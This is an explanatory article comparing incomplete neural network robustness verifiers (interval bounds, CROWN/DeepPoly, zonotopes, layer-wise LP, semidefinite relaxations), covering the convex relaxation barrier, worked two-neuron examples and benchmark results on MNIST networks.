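# Large-scale empirical comparisons of incomplete neural network verifiers

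## What does an incomplete verifier compute, and how are two of them compared?

An incomplete neural network verifier is an algorithm that tries to prove that no small change to an input can alter a network's answer. Verifiers are meant to address adversarial examples, which are inputs, most often images, that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but that the network gets wrong. Attack programs search for such inputs, but when a search finds none, a better search might have found one. A verifier instead aims for a proof that covers every allowed change. It is called incomplete because it can fail to find a proof even when no allowed change alters the answer. In exchange, it scales to larger networks than an exact method does.

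Many incomplete verifiers exist, and their descriptions alone don't show which one proves the most or how much computation the extra proofs take. Two large-scale studies tried to find out. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bound that one large family of verifiers can reach. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, gathered more than 20 verification and training methods in one toolbox. Competitions and further comparisons followed. Reading the results tables from any of this work requires some knowledge of what a verifier computes.

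### The margin and its lower bound

A classifier gives every class a score and answers with the class that scores highest. Fix a test input x₀ whose true class is t, and let an attacker move each coordinate of x₀ (each pixel, say) by at most ε. The inputs within reach form a box, the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀. For a rival class k, the margin is the true class's score minus the rival's. The verification problem is to find the smallest margin in the box:

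M(k) = min { score of t at x − score of k at x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε }

If M(k) is positive for every rival k, the true class has the highest score everywhere in the box and the input is robust. For a network with ten classes, there are nine such problems per input.

Finding M exactly is hard. The networks in these studies mostly alternate affine layers (multiply by a matrix, add a constant) with ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Every ReLU puts a kink in the function, so the minimisation is not convex, and deciding whether M is positive is NP-complete. An incomplete verifier therefore computes a number L that never exceeds M. If L is positive, then M ≥ L > 0 and the input is robust, even if L is far below M. If L is zero or negative, M may be positive or negative, so the verifier returns "unknown".

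A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example in the box. Any method that computes a true lower bound is sound, at least in exact arithmetic. Under the usual definition, restated in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), a complete verifier also either proves the property or produces a real counterexample, given enough time. Li and colleagues describe soundness as ruling out false positives (certificates for inputs that are not robust) and completeness as ruling out false negatives.

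An incomplete verifier is not guaranteed to settle every instance, but its success rate can still be high. *E-Globe* (2026) describes a formally incomplete verifier that, in its authors' experience, settles nearly every instance. Most complete verifiers run an incomplete one inside a branch-and-bound search. Li and colleagues also classify probabilistic methods as incomplete, which certify a noise-averaged version of a network with, say, 99.9% confidence. They benchmark these methods separately because a probabilistic certificate means something different from a deterministic one.

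### What each method keeps of a ReLU

The cheapest bounds come from interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries one lower and one upper number per neuron through the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. An affine layer Wz + b then gives

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

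where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU turns limits l and u into max(l, 0) and max(u, 0). The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

Even here, the bound depends on how the last step is computed. Suppose the true class scores h + 1 and the rival scores h, where h lies between 0 and 5. Bounding the scores separately gives at least 1 for the true class and at most 5 for the rival, so the margin is at least −4. Subtracting the two formulas first gives a margin of exactly 1. Gowal and colleagues combine the final affine layer with the margin calculation for this reason.

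Inside the network, intervals lose every link between one neuron and the next. A verifier that wants to keep some of those links needs a description of how a ReLU's output y depends on its input z. Let l and u be limits on z over the box. If l ≥ 0 then y = z, and if u ≤ 0 then y = 0; in both cases the neuron is stable and the description is exact. If l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable, and the standard relaxation replaces the kinked graph by three inequalities:

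y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph between l and u, so no convex relaxation of that single neuron can fit more closely with the same limits.

The layer-wise linear program (LP) uses the full triangle for every unstable neuron. A solver then finds the smallest margin that all the inequalities and the affine layers permit. Linear bound propagation, used by the verifiers CROWN and DeepPoly, keeps the upper edge but replaces the two lower edges with a single line y ≥ αz, where the slope α is between 0 and 1 and can differ between neurons. Zonotope bounds, as in DeepZ and Fast-Lin, fix that slope at u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. Interval bounds keep only 0 ≤ y ≤ u.

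*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines relaxation error as the area between the lines and the ReLU. For l = −1 and u = 3, this area is 1.5 for the triangle, 3 for the zonotope's parallelogram, and 12 for the interval box. For linear bound propagation, it is 2 with α = 1 and 6 with α = 0. CROWN and DeepPoly use l and u to pick the slope that keeps this error small, so here they choose α = 1.

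Giving up an edge of the triangle buys speed, because one lower and one upper line per neuron make the solver unnecessary. The verifier starts from the margin, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To bound it from below, the verifier replaces each output that has a positive weight by its lower line and each output that has a negative weight by its upper line. The result is a linear function of the ReLU inputs, and the affine layer turns it into a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the step leads back to a linear function A·x + c of the network's input, whose minimum over the box has a closed form:

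A·x₀ + c − ε‖A‖₁

Here ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of A's entries. Every hidden layer needs its own l and u, so the verifier repeats this back-substitution for each one. Salman and colleagues say the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. Interval bounds are the extreme case, in which the verifier stops back-substituting after one layer, turns the result into numbers and starts again.

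### An example with three answers

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden neurons, y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The task is to find the largest value of y₁ + y₂ when both inputs range from −1 to 1.

The true maximum is 2. The sum equals 2x₁ where both ReLUs are active, and x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ where only one is active. None of these can exceed 2, and the sum equals 2 everywhere on the edge x₁ = 1.

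Each ReLU input lies between −2 and 2, so each output is at most 2, and interval bounds add these two limits to get 4. No input reaches 4, because one neuron would need x₂ = 1 and the other x₂ = −1.

The triangle does better. With l = −2 and u = 2 its upper edge reads y ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two edges gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, but interval bounds miss this because they discard the outputs' shared dependence on x₂. The LP cannot improve on 3, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the triangles allow y₁ = y₂ = 1.5, although the network's actual values there are both 1. Linear bound propagation also gives 3, because both outputs enter the sum with positive weight. An upper bound therefore needs only the triangles' upper edges, which linear bound propagation keeps in full.

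The smallest value of the same sum, which is truly 0, brings out the difference in the lower lines:

| Method | Upper bound on y₁ + y₂ | Lower bound on y₁ + y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4 | 0 |
| Zonotope bounds | 3 | −1 |
| Linear bound propagation, α = 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Linear bound propagation, α = 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Layer-wise LP | 3 | 0 |
| True value | 2 | 0 |

The zonotope's lower lines add up to x₁, which can be as low as −1. Even the crude interval method gives a tighter lower bound here. When l = −2 and u = 2, the slopes α = 0 and α = 1 enclose equal areas, yet one gives the exact answer and the other misses by 2. Area is therefore only a rule of thumb for the quality of the final bound.

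Suppose the network is safe if y₁ + y₂ is at most some limit. The margin is the limit minus the sum, so an upper bound on the sum gives a lower bound on the margin. For a limit of 3.5, linear bound propagation and the LP prove a margin of at least 0.5, while interval bounds prove only −0.5 and return "unknown". For a limit of 2.5, the property is true with a smallest margin of 0.5, but all three methods fail to prove it and return "unknown". For a limit of 1.8, the property is false, and they again return "unknown".

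The remaining gap between 3 and 2 comes from relaxing the two neurons separately. Semidefinite and multi-neuron relaxations constrain y₁ and y₂ jointly and can close some of that gap, though *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that even the most precise layer-by-layer relaxation is incomplete.

The limits l and u matter as much as the shape of the relaxation. In the example they are exact, because only one affine layer precedes the ReLUs. Deeper in a network, a verifier has to estimate these intermediate bounds, and loose estimates make the triangles larger. If a faster method had given −3 and 3 instead of −2 and 2, the upper edge would have been y ≤ z/2 + 1.5 and the LP would have returned 4, no better than intervals. In practice the limits usually come from a faster propagation method, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes. Salman and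 colleagues, who wanted the tightest LP possible, instead solved separate linear programs for the lower and upper limits of each hidden neuron. Two programs that are both called "LP verifier" can therefore compute different bounds on the same network.

### Three reported quantities

Studies rarely report the bounds themselves. The most common figure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a given ε. Other studies give an upper bound on the robust error, which is the share of test inputs that some allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify. This upper bound is 100% minus the certified accuracy, so a certified accuracy of 40% means that the robust error is at most 60%.

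The third figure, certified radius, is the largest ε at which the verifier still succeeds on a given input. Studies find it by binary search. If the inputs in the example range from −ε to ε, the true maximum of the sum is 2ε, the LP bound is 3ε and the interval bound is 4ε. With a limit of 3 on the sum, the property holds up to ε = 1.5, but the LP certifies it only up to 1 and interval bounds only up to 0.75.

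In this example, the choice of ε also affects how the two methods compare on certified accuracy. Both succeed at ε = 0.7 and both fail at ε = 1.2, so a study that tested only one of those values would record a tie. At ε = 0.9, only the LP succeeds. Comparing by radius avoids this dependence on ε, but it takes several verification runs per input instead of one.

None of the three figures tells how much of the shortfall is the verifier's fault. For that, studies run an attack on the same inputs, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts somewhere in the box, takes small steps that lower the margin, and moves back into the box whenever a step leaves it. Each success is a concrete misclassified input, so it settles that case the other way. The truth then lies in a bracket:

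certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

For a single input, the smallest perturbation that fools the network lies between the certified radius and the smallest one an attack found.

In one test of verifiers, *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses a network that correctly classifies 97.7% of images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.18, the paper's own verifier, MN-BaB, certifies 19.2% of the images as robust, and the empirical upper bound is 37.3%. These figures don't show whether the images in the 18-point gap are robust.

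A wide bracket can result from a weak attack as well as from a loose verifier. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight for which PGD, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no misclassification at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same limit that the network classifies as a two. On some networks, an incomplete verifier can close the bracket without a complete one. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, interval bounds certify 34% of the inputs on a convolutional network trained to suit such bounds, and the accuracy under PGD is also 34%. Only a complete verifier is guaranteed to close the bracket given enough time, and on many networks it runs out of time.

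A study's results depend partly on how it counts unfinished cases. Gowal and colleagues gave a complete solver 10 minutes per image, fell back on a linear program if the solver timed out, and counted the image as attackable if that also failed. Li and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per input and counted every timeout as "not verified". Both conventions are cautious, but they combine two different failures. A certified accuracy of 0% in Li and colleagues' benchmark can mean that the bounds were too loose or that the program was too slow.

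### Precision against runtime

Since a verifier can usually buy tighter bounds with more computing, a ranking by certified accuracy alone favours the slow and a ranking by speed favours the crude. The sensible comparison uses both. The following table holds invented numbers for five imaginary verifiers on one network and one set of images:

| Invented verifier | Certified accuracy | Mean time per image |
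|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.01 s |
| B | 41% | 0.5 s |
| C | 38% | 4 s |
| D | 47% | 90 s |
| E | 47% | 300 s |

There is no reason to run C on this network, because B proves more in an eighth of the time. There is no reason to run E either, because D proves the same share faster. The remaining verifiers, A, B and D, form the precision–runtime frontier, the set of verifiers for which no other verifier proves at least as much in less time on the same networks. The choice among them depends on the job. Someone who must check a million images might use A or B, while someone with a single safety case to make would use D and accept the longer runtime.

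A time limit can change the frontier. If D takes about 90 seconds on every image, a 60-second limit reduces its certified accuracy to 0%, although its bounds are the same. Time limits matter a good deal for the layer-wise LP, which according to Li and colleagues takes several hours to several days per input on a typical network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Salman and colleagues could run it only because they had a cluster with 1,000 CPU nodes.

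Which verifier looks better can also depend on the network used to test it. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* compares MN-BaB with an older toolkit, ERAN. Both programs combine incomplete bounds with further search. On an MNIST network named ConvBig, ERAN is faster and certifies slightly more images, with 78.6% certified in 6.0 seconds on average, against 78.3% in 20.8 seconds for MN-BaB. On ConvSuper, the network with the 18-point bracket, MN-BaB does better on both measures, certifying 19.2% in 86.2 seconds, against 0.5% in 142.0 seconds for ERAN.

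## Which rankings of verifiers are proved, and which are only measured?

Finding out whether MN-BaB or ERAN suits a new network better requires testing both, but some verifiers can be ranked by proof. Suppose that verifiers P and Q minimise the same margin, but P allows only some of the combinations of neuron values that Q allows. Then P's minimum cannot be lower than Q's, whatever the network's weights. Salman and colleagues used relaxations of this kind to put most of the fast verifiers of their time into one framework. Li and colleagues later ranked seven classes of verifier from loosest to tightest, but only part of their ranking is based on theory.

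### One relaxed problem behind many verifiers

The framework treats the value of every neuron as a variable. In each layer, let x be the outputs of the previous layer, z the inputs to the ReLUs and y their outputs. The exact problem is to minimise the margin subject to

z = Wx + b, y = ReLU(z), l ≤ z ≤ u

in every layer, with the network's input confined to the box. Salman and colleagues replace the equation y = ReLU(z) by

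f(z) ≤ y ≤ g(z),

where f is a convex function that never exceeds the ReLU between l and u, and g is a concave function that never falls below it. Everything the real network can do still satisfies these constraints, so the verifier stays sound.

Verifiers within the framework differ in their choice of f and g and in how thoroughly they solve the resulting problem. The layer-wise LP uses the triangle, the tightest choice, and solves the problem exactly. CROWN, DeepPoly, Fast-Lin and DeepZ use a single line for each of f and g and back-substitute. Salman and colleagues call this a greedy solution because it uses each neuron's worst case without regard to the others. Neurify, which adds a branch-and-bound search, uses the same parallel lines as Fast-Lin and DeepZ. Interval bounds also belong to the framework.

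According to Salman and colleagues, Fast-Lin and DeepZ give numerically identical bounds, and so do CROWN and DeepPoly, although DeepZ and DeepPoly also account for floating-point rounding. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, CROWN and DeepPoly certify the same share of inputs on 13 of the 14 networks, which fits this claim. On the remaining network, DeepPoly certifies 7% and CROWN 0%, a difference that the time limit could explain.

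### The dual form and its ceiling

Other verifiers approach the problem through its dual, in which a multiplier on each constraint replaces the constraint itself. The two-neuron network of the previous section shows how this works. There z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the task was to bound y₁ + y₂ from above. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, any number μ gives

y₁ + y₂ = [ReLU(z₁) − μz₁] + [ReLU(z₂) − μz₂] + 2μx₁.

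We now maximise the three terms separately, treating z₁, z₂ and x₁ as independent. Each bracket is at most the larger of 2 − 2μ and 2μ, and the last term is at most 2|μ|. The total is 4 at μ = 0, which matches the interval bound, and reaches its minimum of 3 at μ = ½, which matches the LP bound. Giving the two neurons different multipliers doesn't help, because the problem is symmetric.

Every choice of multipliers yields a valid bound, so a verifier can guess them quickly instead of finding the best ones. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's verifier of 2018 computes its multipliers in one backward pass, using a chosen slope for each ReLU's lower line. Salman and colleagues show that this verifier is Fast-Lin when the slope is u/(u − l), and CROWN when it uses CROWN's slopes. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes the same link geometrically. With slope u/(u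 − l), Wong and Kolter's relaxed set is exactly the zonotope that DeepZ would produce if it dropped no dimensions.

Salman and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that the best value of the relaxed problem's dual equals the minimum of the relaxed problem itself, provided that f and g have bounded slopes. A dual verifier of this type can therefore reach the LP's bound but never exceed it. Textbook proofs of this equality usually assume a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, and a relaxed network may not have one. For example, a neuron whose input is always −1, but whose stated limits are −1 and 1, must lie at a corner of its triangle. The proof avoids the assumption by showing that small changes to the constraints move the minimum only a little.

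Theorem 4.2 concerns a more promising idea from Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues, which is to take the dual of the exact problem without relaxing the ReLU. The calculation above did this, since its brackets contain the real ReLU, but it still gave 3 because of how the dual treats each neuron. The true maximum is 2. Once the multipliers have separated the neurons, each bracket is a linear function of the pair (z, y), and a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull. The convex hull of the ReLU's graph is the triangle, so the dual of the exact problem gives the same bound as the dual of the triangle relaxation. Dvijotham and colleagues had proved this for ReLU networks. Salman and colleagues extend it to every layer in which no two outputs share an input, which includes sigmoid layers and max pooling with disjoint windows.

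Together, the theorems show that, given the same limits l and u, no verifier that relaxes each neuron separately can prove a larger margin than the layer-wise LP, whether it works with the original variables or with multipliers. This is called the convex relaxation barrier. It also applies to verifiers that compute their own limits if the layer-wise LP also uses linear programming to compute its limits. The LP's limits in the second layer are then at least as tight as theirs, so its triangles there are no larger, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

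The theorems don't give the distance between the ceiling and the true value, and that distance can be zero. Salman and colleagues used their 22 CPU-years of computation to measure it.

### What the ceiling does not cover

The tightest relaxation in this framework is the tightest only for a single layer, and a relaxation that covers more of the network at once can be tighter. Salman and colleagues identify three ways the layer-wise problem loses precision. First, it relaxes each layer over a box, with separate bounds on each neuron's input, which ignores how the inputs of neighbouring neurons vary together. Second, it computes the bounds recursively, so looseness in early layers grows in later ones. Third, it loses some precision at every unstable neuron.

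A method that avoids any of these losses may exceed the ceiling. Semidefinite relaxations model interactions between neurons in the same layer. Ross Anderson and colleagues relax a ReLU jointly with the affine layer that feeds it, an approach that later multi-neuron verifiers share. Branch and bound removes unstable neurons by splitting them into cases. Probabilistic methods and verifiers that bound a Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input moves) also lie outside the framework. But Salman and colleagues say that none of the alternatives they list is strictly better in general than methods within it.

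### The seven ranks and their evidence

Li and colleagues include several of these outside methods in their ranking of deterministic verifiers for general networks. They call linear bound propagation "polyhedra". In the table below, D is the number of layers and w is the number of neurons per layer, so running the network once takes time proportional to Dw².

| Rank | Class | Time complexity | Evidence for placing it above the rank before |
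|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (loosest) | Lipschitz bounds | Dw² | – |
| 2 | Interval bounds | Dw² | Li and colleagues' benchmark |
| 3 | Zonotope | Dw³ | Li and colleagues' benchmark |
| 4 | Polyhedra and duality | Dw³ | Theory, credited to Salman and colleagues |
| 5 | Layer-wise LP | Polynomial, above Dw³ | Theory, credited to Salman and colleagues |
| 6 | Semidefinite relaxation | Polynomial, above Dw³ | Observations in a paper on a fast semidefinite solver |
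| 7 (tightest) | Multi-neuron relaxation | From Dw³ to 2^(Dw) | Observations in the paper on PRIMA, a multi-neuron verifier |

The last row gives a range because the user of a multi-neuron verifier can cap the number of constraints. For linear bound propagation, the column lists time as proportional to depth, whereas Salman and colleagues list it as proportional to the square of the depth. The two figures probably describe different variants. Li and colleagues describe one that carries linear functions of the input forward from one layer to the next. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, develop the same forward scheme as a relaxed form of CROWN that needs less computation. They confirm that the original CROWN's running time grows with the square of the depth. It also needed more than 12 GB of memory for a single CIFAR-10 image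 on a small four-layer convolutional network.

The theoretical ranking of zonotope, polyhedra and LP verifiers assumes that they all use the same intermediate bounds. Without that assumption, LP can give looser bounds than polyhedra. In the two-neuron example, loose intermediate bounds pushed the LP's upper bound above the one that linear bound propagation reaches with correct intermediate bounds. Real verifiers can differ in the same way. *Beta-CROWN* explains that the usual LP verifier has to keep its intermediate bounds fixed, whereas its own method can tighten them together with the final bound. The paper reports that this generally gives better bounds than typical LP verifiers when both have to respect the case splits of a branch-and-bound search.

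The verifiers within a class also vary more than its single rank suggests. Li and colleagues put Fast-Lin with the polyhedra, one rank above the zonotopes, although its bounds are numerically identical to those of DeepZ, a zonotope verifier. Their duality class contains Wong and Kolter's verifier, which they describe as equivalent to polyhedra, and three methods they describe as equivalent to the LP, one rank higher.

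The two lowest steps also don't hold throughout the benchmark that supports them. On the smallest adversarially trained network, the Lipschitz-based verifier RecurJac certifies 14% of inputs and interval bounds certify none. The step from intervals to zonotopes also depends on the implementation. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) proves that intervals can be more precise than zonotopes when only the interval method carries symbolic expressions through the network. Unlike DeepZ's, the zonotopes in that theorem lose all relations among unstable neurons.

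### A network that reverses the order

A small change to the two-neuron network is enough to turn the middle of the ranking upside down. Let

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 0.1) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1),

with both inputs between −1 and 1, and bound y₁ + y₂ from below. The true minimum is 0, which the network reaches at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0. Interval bounds give 0, since no ReLU output is negative, and the LP gives 0 for the same reason.

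Both ReLU inputs range from −1.9 to 2.1. The zonotope's lower line has slope 2.1/4 = 0.525, so the two lines add up to 0.525 × (2x₁ + 0.2), which falls to −0.945 at x₁ = −1. CROWN uses whichever of the slopes 0 and 1 encloses the smaller area. Slope 1 encloses 3.8 and slope 0 encloses 4.2, so CROWN uses slope 1. Its lower lines add up to 2x₁ + 0.2, which falls to −1.8 at the same point. On this network, intervals give a tighter lower bound than zonotopes, and zonotopes give a tighter one than polyhedra, the reverse of ranks 2 to 4. If the margin were y₁ + y₂ + 0.5, interval bounds would certify the input, and the two supposedly tighter methods would return "unknown".

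A small change to both constants, from 0.1 to −0.1, makes CROWN tighter than the zonotope again. The inputs then range from −2.1 to 1.9, so the area rule chooses slope 0 and CROWN's lower bound is exactly 0, while the zonotope's is −1.045.

A program that also computes interval bounds can keep the larger of its two lower bounds, which is sound because both are. On the original network it would return 0 instead of −1.8. But this precaution doesn't put polyhedra back above zonotopes in general. Return to the constants of 0.1, add a third neuron y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + 1), which is stable and so equals x₁ + 1, and bound y₁ + y₂ − y₃:

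| Method | y₁ + y₂, constants 0.1 | y₁ + y₂, constants −0.1 | y₁ + y₂ − y₃, constants 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Zonotope | −0.945 | −1.045 | −0.945 |
| CROWN, slope by the area rule | −1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Linear bound propagation, best slope | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Layer-wise LP | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| True minimum | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |

In the last column, the better of CROWN and intervals is −1.8, still far below the zonotope's −0.945. All the methods here use the same exact bounds on the ReLU inputs, so the order fails even though the condition in Li and colleagues' footnote holds. A better slope does fix linear bound propagation. With a slope of ½ for both unstable neurons, it gives the same bound as the LP, which is exact in this example.

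### What is proved about polyhedra and zonotopes

Whether polyhedra always beat zonotopes depends on what "polyhedra" means. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses the word for the full triangle, which it notes lies inside both the zonotope's parallelogram and the interval box. A verifier that solves the problem over full triangles can therefore never do worse than either method, given the same limits l and u on each neuron's input z. CROWN and DeepPoly drop one of the triangle's two lower edges, so their shape can extend outside the parallelogram. For example, at z = l, a lower line of slope 1 reaches l, while the zonotope's lower line reaches ul/(u − l), which is closer to zero.

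Linear bound propagation with the best possible slopes is also proved to be at least as good as Fast-Lin, and hence DeepZ. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN, shows that Fast-Lin is the special case in which the upper and lower slopes agree, so a search over all slopes includes it. The proof does not cover a fixed rule that picks one slope per neuron from l and u.

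The support for ranking CROWN and DeepPoly, with their default rules, above Fast-Lin and DeepZ is experimental. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN's certified lower bounds on the smallest adversarial perturbation were up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes DeepPoly as "often strictly more precise than DeepZ", and *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) also reports that it is often more precise in experiments. Salman and colleagues write only that CROWN and DeepPoly "can achieve" better results. Li and colleagues' "Zonotope < Polyhedra" is stronger than this evidence supports, unless it refers to the best slopes rather than the default ones.

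The comparison with intervals has the same structure, and here the failure has been observed in practice. CROWN is usually much tighter than interval bounds, but it often gives very loose results on networks trained with interval bounds. Lyu and colleagues trace this to poorly chosen lower lines and prove that, with suitably chosen lines, CROWN is never looser than interval bounds. Slope 0 at every unstable neuron is one such choice, because the region 0 ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) lies inside the interval box 0 ≤ y ≤ u. But this choice doesn't always improve on intervals. In the three-neuron example, both give −2.

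### Above the linear program

The two highest steps of the ranking have not been proved in general. Salman and colleagues point out that either the semidefinite relaxation or the LP can be tighter, although Raghunathan and colleagues present their semidefinite relaxation as tighter than its predecessors. It is tighter on examples that Raghunathan and colleagues constructed, including a two-neuron network where it gives a bound of 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and the LP gives 3. The semidefinite relaxation tracks squares and products of the neurons' values, so it can use the fact that z₁² + z₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂² ≤ 4, which means that z₁ and z₂ cannot both be near 2 or −2.

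According to Salman and colleagues, the LP gives a tighter bound than the semidefinite method when a layer has only one neuron. There are then no interactions between neurons to exploit, and the LP's triangle is already the convex hull of the ReLU's graph. The semidefinite method writes the ReLU as y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y² = yz, and it usually expresses the limits l ≤ z ≤ u as (z − l)(u − z) ≥ 0. It then replaces each product with its own variable and requires only that the matrix of these variables have no negative eigenvalue. For l = −1 and u = 4, this allows y to be as large as 1 at z = 0, while the triangle allows at most 0.8. If the semidefinite program also included the upper edge of every triangle as a constraint and used the same limits as the LP, its bound could never be worse than the LP's.

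By the same reasoning, a multi-neuron relaxation that keeps every triangle, adds joint constraints and is solved exactly is at least as tight as the LP with the same limits. Multi-neuron and semidefinite relaxations can't be ranked this way, and papers disagree about which are tighter. Li and colleagues rank multi-neuron methods higher, based on observations in the PRIMA paper. *Beta-CROWN* describes semidefinite verifiers as typically the tightest incomplete ones, though they need a great deal of computation. Li and colleagues' own benchmark can't settle this, because neither of the semidefinite programs they ran certified any input within the 60-second limit.

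## How much does the tightest layer-wise linear program gain over fast bounds?

The convex relaxation barrier matters in practice only if the layer-wise LP bound falls well short of the true margin. Salman and colleagues measured this gap on a range of networks, along with the LP's gain over a fast verifier. They concluded that even the best LP does not come close to closing the gap. Their tables support this for normally and adversarially trained networks, but the LP bound is almost exact on some networks trained with a verifier.

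### From LP-GREEDY to LP-ALL

The study compares three verifiers, which differ in how much of the computation they leave to an LP solver.

LP-GREEDY is Wong and Kolter's verifier with slope u/(u − l), so it gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin and DeepZ and uses no solver. LP-LAST takes the limits l and u for every hidden neuron from LP-GREEDY, builds the full triangle for every unstable neuron, and solves one LP for each rival class to bound the margin. LP-ALL also uses the solver to compute the limits. Layer by layer, it minimises and maximises each neuron's input over the triangles of all earlier layers, then uses the two results to build that neuron's own triangle. It then bounds the margin in the same way as LP-LAST.

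LP-ALL needs all these programs because one loose pair of limits in an early layer can loosen the limits in every later one.

We can see what each step contributes by adding a second layer to the two-neuron network from earlier. Let y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with inputs between −1 and 1, and let s = y₁ + y₂. The new layer computes w₁ = ReLU(s − 1) and w₂ = ReLU(s), and we want an upper bound on w₁ − w₂. The true maximum is 0, because w₁ never exceeds w₂ and both are 0 when s = 0.

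- LP-GREEDY finds that s lies between −1 and 3, so it treats both new neurons as unstable. Its lines are w₁ ≤ (s + 1)/2 and w₂ ≥ 3s/4, which give w₁ − w₂ ≤ 1/2 − s/4. Its lower limit of −1 for s turns this into 0.75.
- LP-LAST keeps those limits but can use the edge w₂ ≥ s, which gives 1/2 − s/2. It also knows that y₁ and y₂ are not negative, so s ≥ 0 and the bound is 0.5.
- LP-ALL first solves for the limits of s and gets 0 and 3. Now w₂ is stable and equals s, and the upper edge for w₁ tightens to 2s/3. The difference is at most −s/3, so the bound is 0, which is exact.

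LP-ALL solves five programs here: four for the limits of the two new neurons and one for the final bound. LP-LAST solves one.

The study did not include CROWN or DeepPoly, which are often tighter than Fast-Lin and DeepZ, so LP-ALL probably gained somewhat less over the best fast verifier of the time than it did over LP-GREEDY.

### The cost of LP-ALL

Salman and colleagues estimate how long the linear programs would take for ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons. Roughly one program per neuron and image makes 100,000 programs, which would take one machine about 11 days at 10 seconds each. Counting each neuron's lower and upper bounds as separate programs would double that time.

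The study needed around 100 million linear programs. Programs for the same layer don't depend on one another, so the team could run them in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, each with two virtual CPUs and 7 GB of memory. The computation took 22 CPU-years in total, or about 7 seconds per program. Even small scheduling delays add up with jobs this short, so the team built a scheduler with very low latency.

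The average solve time rose with the width and depth of the network. It also rose from layer to layer, since the program for each neuron includes every layer before it. Robustly trained networks seemed to take longer than normally trained or untrained ones, although mixed-integer solvers show the opposite pattern. The team suggests that their code may have wasted time on stable neurons, which the mixed-integer code exploits. The 22 CPU-years are the running time of one implementation with an open-source solver (ECOS), and a better implementation could probably do the same work in less time.

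### Robust error on MNIST

The most informative experiment uses networks small enough for a complete method. MLP-A has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and MLP-B has two hidden layers of 100. In the network names, the prefix NOR means normal training, ADV means training on PGD's adversarial examples, and LPD means training to minimise a loss based on Wong and Kolter's dual bound. Each ADV or LPD network was trained at the ε used to test it, so rows with different ε describe different networks, while the NOR rows all describe one network.

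The complete method is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which gives each unstable ReLU a yes-or-no variable for its two cases. With a time limit of 3,600 seconds, it finished on the LPD networks and returned exact values. On the other networks it often ran out of time, leaving only a range for the true robust error. The last column below, calculated from the study's figures, gives the share of LP-GREEDY's excess over the true robust error that LP-ALL removes. The share is given as a range where the exact robust error is unknown.

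| Network | ε | LP-GREEDY (upper bound) | LP-ALL (upper bound) | True robust error, from MILP | PGD (lower bound) | Test error | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.03 | 13.40% | 10.04% | 4.18–5.78% | 4.17% | 1.53% | 36–44% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.05 | 33.09% | 23.29% | 6.11–11.38% | 6.06% | 1.62% | 36–45% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 16.25–34.37% | 15.86% | 3.33% | 18–26% |
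| ADV-MLP-A | 0.1 | 67.50% | 60.14% | 14.36–30.81% | 11.51% | 4.18% | 14–20% |
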